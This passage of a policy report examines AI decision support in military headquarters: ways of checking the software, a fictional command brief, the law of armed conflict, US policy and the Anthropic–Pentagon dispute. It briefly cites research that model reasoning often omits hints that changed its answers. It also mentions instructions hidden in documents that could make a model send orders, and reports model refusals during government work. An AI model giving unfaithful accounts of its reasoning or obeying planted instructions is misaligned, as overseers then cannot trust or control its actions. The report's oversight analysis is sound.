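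Requiring a dissenting view works better if the dissenter believes it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, compared groups in which one person really disagreed with groups in which someone played the role of dissenter. The groups with real dissent produced more and better solutions. A headquarters should therefore record any real objection from an officer, and ask a person or a language model to invent a counterargument only if nobody disagrees.

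Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's can help them resist its errors, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, so a busy staff could use the method.

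The case for giving language models narrow roles rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco prefer limited tools to one large language model that "does it all". If a model can only search for passages, an instruction hidden in a document cannot make it send an order. A narrow task is also easier to test because it usually has a right answer. But using several narrow tools requires more handovers, and a warning or an exercise label can be lost at each one.

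Logs help investigators after a mistake, and they may also make people more careful beforehand. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-related errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want logs to include the model's written reasoning, which is useful but incomplete evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints and found that when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Logs should therefore also record which documents the model received and which tools it used.

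Aviation provides the best evidence on practising without the system. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Planning an operation is closer to the mental tasks, so a headquarters should practise making whole decisions without the software, not just using paper maps and radios.

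### The brief at 06:20

The staff at the fictional headquarters now use these safeguards. At 06:05 the commander reads one line on each issue and writes down a first choice, which is to send the squadron to the drones. Meanwhile, an intelligence officer who has not seen the software's ranking scans the headlines of all 200 reports in chronological order. At three seconds each, this takes ten minutes. She notices that the jamming began soon after the launchers left, and opens the three reports. A language model drafts the brief, and another officer checks each claim against its source.

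| Part of the brief | What the commander reads |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Send the squadron to the launchers. |
| Reason | The jamming began ten minutes after the launchers left and may be protecting them. [Links to three reports] |
| Uncertainty | A launch is unlikely (about 31%) but would do the most damage. We have low confidence in this estimate because the connection depends on timing alone. |
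| Disagreement | The software ranks the drones first. The operations officer agrees, because the local posts may get little warning of an attack. |
| What would change the recommendation | Records showing that jamming often starts at this hour. |
| Other issues | Local posts report on the drones every ten minutes. The navy shadows the ship, which is very unlikely to carry weapons parts (14%). The national cyber agency handles the port. Aircraft near the jamming move to another base. |
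| Not known | Where the jammer is, what the launcher crews intend, and who the hackers are. |

The 31% is based on a rough judgement about the timing of the jamming, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact figure. The expected loss from the launchers stays higher than that from the drones as long as jamming at that hour is at least 1.4 times as likely when a launch is coming as when one isn't. If the air base's records showed jamming at six o'clock on most mornings, that ratio would fall close to 1 and the drones would return to the top of the list.

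The commander can ask the air officer about those records and still decide by 06:25. If the commander sides with the operations officer, the log would show that the choice was deliberate. The officer found the connection because she sorted the reports by time. If the only clue had been a radio frequency shared by the jammer and the launchers, she would probably have missed it too.

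## Law, policy and responsibility

The staff at the fictional headquarters chose their own safeguards. But if the launchers prepare to fire and the commander considers attacking them, the law of armed conflict requires some of those checks.

### What the law requires of someone who relies on a brief

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, although the United States accepts that many of the rules bind every state as customary law. The rules contain nothing specific to software, so they apply equally whether a program suggested the target or an officer found it.

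| Rule | What it requires | What this means for someone using a synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives | Treat a label such as "launcher site" as a claim, and ask what supports it and how old it is |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage | See the harm and the advantage separately, with the uncertainty in each |
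| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and stop the attack if the target turns out to be wrong | Find out what the software checked and what it could not check |

Under the treaty, people and buildings such as houses and schools are presumed civilian in case of doubt. The US military's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. A classifier has no such presumption unless its designers add one, because it sorts every object to one side of a threshold. The treaty doesn't define "doubt" as a percentage, so whoever sets the threshold is making a legal judgement, perhaps without knowing it.

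Weighted scores are a poor way to judge proportionality, because a high score for military advantage can offset a level of civilian harm that makes the attack illegal. A legal limit has to be a hard limit, and a person has to apply it, since no formula converts civilian deaths into units of military advantage.

The duty to take feasible precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, so it applies to the staff who assemble the brief as well as the commander who approves it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The UN mission found that the United States had not met this standard at Minab. Lack of time can be one of the circumstances, but it is a weaker excuse if the headquarters itself chose a tempo that left 72 seconds for each decision. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

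Courts judge commanders by what they could have known at the time. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander can therefore be wrong without breaking the law. Relying on software is easier to defend if the headquarters has tested it on similar targets and the commander knows its error rate, and harder to defend if nobody followed up a warning it displayed.

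The same standard can count against a commander who refuses to use AI. If a program that compares old and new satellite images is available and takes two minutes, running it may be a feasible precaution.

Different rules apply to the merchant ship. In peacetime, a warship can board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only with permission or on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy. In a war between states, the *San Remo Manual* (1994), a restatement of the law by experts, allows warring navies to search neutral merchant ships if they have reasonable grounds to suspect them of carrying contraband. It is unclear from the manual whether a 14% chance is enough. In the real case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's mistake was not evidence, but an officer who received it as a standard intelligence report could reasonably have believed there were grounds for a search.

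### Whether decision support needs a legal review

Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to review every "new weapon, means or method of warfare" before they use it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers decision-support systems.

Those who think the software doesn't need a weapons review point out that it injures nobody. Armies have never reviewed maps, radios or filing systems as weapons, and reviewing every program that affects a decision would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. On this view, the rules on precautions already cover bad advice, because they apply each time somebody uses that advice.

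Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36* (2022) that states should review systems that shape decisions about the use of force, because such a system can change how an army fights as much as a new weapon does. A review before purchase can also find faults that no commander could detect during an attack, such as a training set that labels civil defence workers as militants.

The second argument is stronger for software that selects or ranks targets than for a tool that summarises cables. A sensible test would be whether the output normally leads to an attack without anyone repeating the analysis. Software that meets this test would need more than one review because its underlying model can change, as it did when Palantir replaced the language model in Maven within months. A state that takes the narrow view can still carry out such reviews as a matter of policy.

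### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

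A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". The directive doesn't require that, and it sets out how senior officials can approve autonomous weapons.

The main argument that the directive doesn't cover decision support is that it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that ranks reports or drafts a brief cannot fire anything. However, the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with "all related equipment", and the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to operators and rank them. Under these definitions, the directive might cover Maven when it sends an approved target to the artillery.

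Even this broad reading would add little, because the directive requires testing and training for semi-autonomous weapons but exempts them from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have become public by late November.

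CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the largest change. It argues that the definition of a weapon system should include the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. The CSIS proposal would close the gap for targeting software, but it would not cover the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, because that chatbot only helped to write a report.

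Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply is about current practice, so it doesn't contradict the chapter on what may come.

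### American strategy, legislation and staffing

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 covers decision support more directly than the directive does, but it mostly aims to speed up adoption. According to GAO, it says that responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that strategy documents keep military leaders responsible for decisions. Those documents don't say how much checking a leader has to do.

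The June memorandum removed some rules that did apply to advice by cancelling President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued with it. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight. It had also prohibited them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. The report on the Chinese ship circulated before the cancellation, so the second prohibition may have applied to it. If so, a written rule alone was not enough to prevent the mistake.

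The White House ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex within 90 days, and standard testing methods within 120 days. These documents may restore some of the cancelled rules, but the public will not be able to read the annex.

In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a team from several of its offices to assess and oversee AI models. The act set deadlines of June 2026 for creating the team and June 2027 for producing a common framework for assessing models. Because the framework concerns models rather than weapons, it could apply to a language model that only writes briefs. Whether it also covers the whole chain from reports to order depends on how the team writes it.

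The Senate's defence bill for 2027 goes further. According to NOTUS, it would prohibit the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would therefore cover planning as well as the final order, but it doesn't define the judgement it requires. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, another provision would require the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver under Directive 3000.09. In June the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor.

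The Pentagon also has six responsible-AI tenets, which cover decision support and encourage monitoring after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo and are "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials GAO surveyed said the requirements for their projects did not align with the tenets.

The office that promotes the tenets is short of staff, and Pentagon officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill its vacant posts during a reorganisation. Military Times reports that a council where different parts of the Pentagon discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said more collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. More staff could help projects follow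 the tenets, but the tenets would still be optional.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits through their contracts. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic objected to two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither limit would have stopped Claude from summarising reports or suggesting targets for a person to approve, both of which it was already doing in Maven.

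After talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and formalized the decision on 3 March 2026. He relied on two laws that allow the Pentagon to exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

The Pentagon argues that an armed force cannot depend on a tool whose maker may object during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon said a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and a company should not add its own restrictions.

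Anthropic argued that it had openly declined two uses and sabotaged nothing. It also argued that the law requires malicious intent for a supply chain risk designation, that the Pentagon had less drastic options, and that the designation punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. Anthropic later resolved the refusals the government cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after deployment.

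In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. The two courts therefore applied different laws and also disagreed about the government's motive.

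In practice, one lawful designation is enough for the Pentagon to exclude Claude. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling could discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports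 that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon is right that an unexpected refusal is a reliability problem, and testing before deployment could find many such refusals. But removing the limits a supplier sets on a model's use doesn't make the model's advice more accurate. A contract is also a poor substitute for public rules, because it binds only one supplier and the buyer can choose another.

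### Allies, the United Nations and nuclear weapons

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles for responsible use, including traceability and clear human responsibility. They apply to all military AI, whether it is used for a summary or a strike order. But they are political commitments, and the allies have different legal obligations. Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, while the United States and Turkey are not. Officers from different allied countries may therefore need different legal advice when working from the same NATO target list. The European Union's AI Act is binding but doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

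The United Nations discusses autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate talks. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, by 159 votes to 2, affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution also asked for states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, which includes decision support.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

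Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. Its recommendations on decision support are less specific. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2019), it wrote that such systems should improve human decision-making, not replace it. This is a sensible aim, but it gives a headquarters no way to check whether its systems meet it.

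The most prominent nuclear commitment covers only the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could order a launch because of a system's false warning of incoming missiles and still act consistently with that statement. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" covers warnings and assessments.

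| Text | Legal force | Does it reach advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, rules on attacks | Binds its parties, and much of it binds other states as custom | Yes, when people use the advice to plan an attack |
| Article 36 | Binds its parties | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can revise it | Mostly not |
| Section 1533 | Binding American law | Yes, through the assessment of models |
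| Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Guidance in a memo | Yes |
| NATO principles and REAIM Blueprint | Political commitments | Yes |
| UN resolution of 2024 | Recommendation | Yes |
| US–China statement of 2024 | Political commitment | No, only the final decision |

Most texts written specifically for AI cover the advice it gives only in non-binding provisions. Section 1533 is an exception, but it regulates how the Pentagon assesses models, not how commanders use their output.

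### Who answers for a mistake

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also concluded that it would be inappropriate to charge senior leaders with crimes, because another agency had given them false information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building.

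Responsibility was already spread thinly before AI, but software adds more people who can each blame someone else. Suppose an analyst passes on a chatbot's answer as a checked report, a program ranks the building named in the report as a target, and a commander approves an attack that kills civilians. The analyst may have broken professional standards and could face discipline, but carelessness alone is generally not enough for a war crime.

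The commander's criminal liability depends on what the brief showed. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who honestly believed that the building was a barracks had neither. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, meaning that a person knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Under that standard, a commander who dismissed repeated warnings would be more exposed than one whose software did not show them. This gives commanders an incentive to see fewer warnings, unless armed forces also penalise them for failing to ask. Command responsibility does not make commanders liable for a program's errors, because it covers crimes by their subordinates, and a program cannot commit a crime.

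Developers may have made the error more likely by using poor training data or a display that hid a record's age. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects military contractors from many claims about faulty designs if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. That protection makes more sense for the helicopter door in that case than for software that the contractor keeps changing.

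The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on "the human operator and the chain of command". It would be wrong to blame the software itself, but the official's statement leaves out the people who built it, maintained its database or decided how many seconds each operator would have. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A junior officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is clearly at risk of being blamed in this way.

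States have the clearest responsibility. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove which officer or program caused the mistake. Victims still have to show a violation, and an honest mistake after reasonable checks may not be one. They rarely have a court that will hear their claim, and the evidence is usually in classified logs.

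In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody intended it or acted recklessly. The same rule could apply to attacks that rely on decision support. It would compensate families without requiring anyone to identify one guilty person, but if the money came from the general budget, the payment would give an office that kept a faulty database little reason to correct it.
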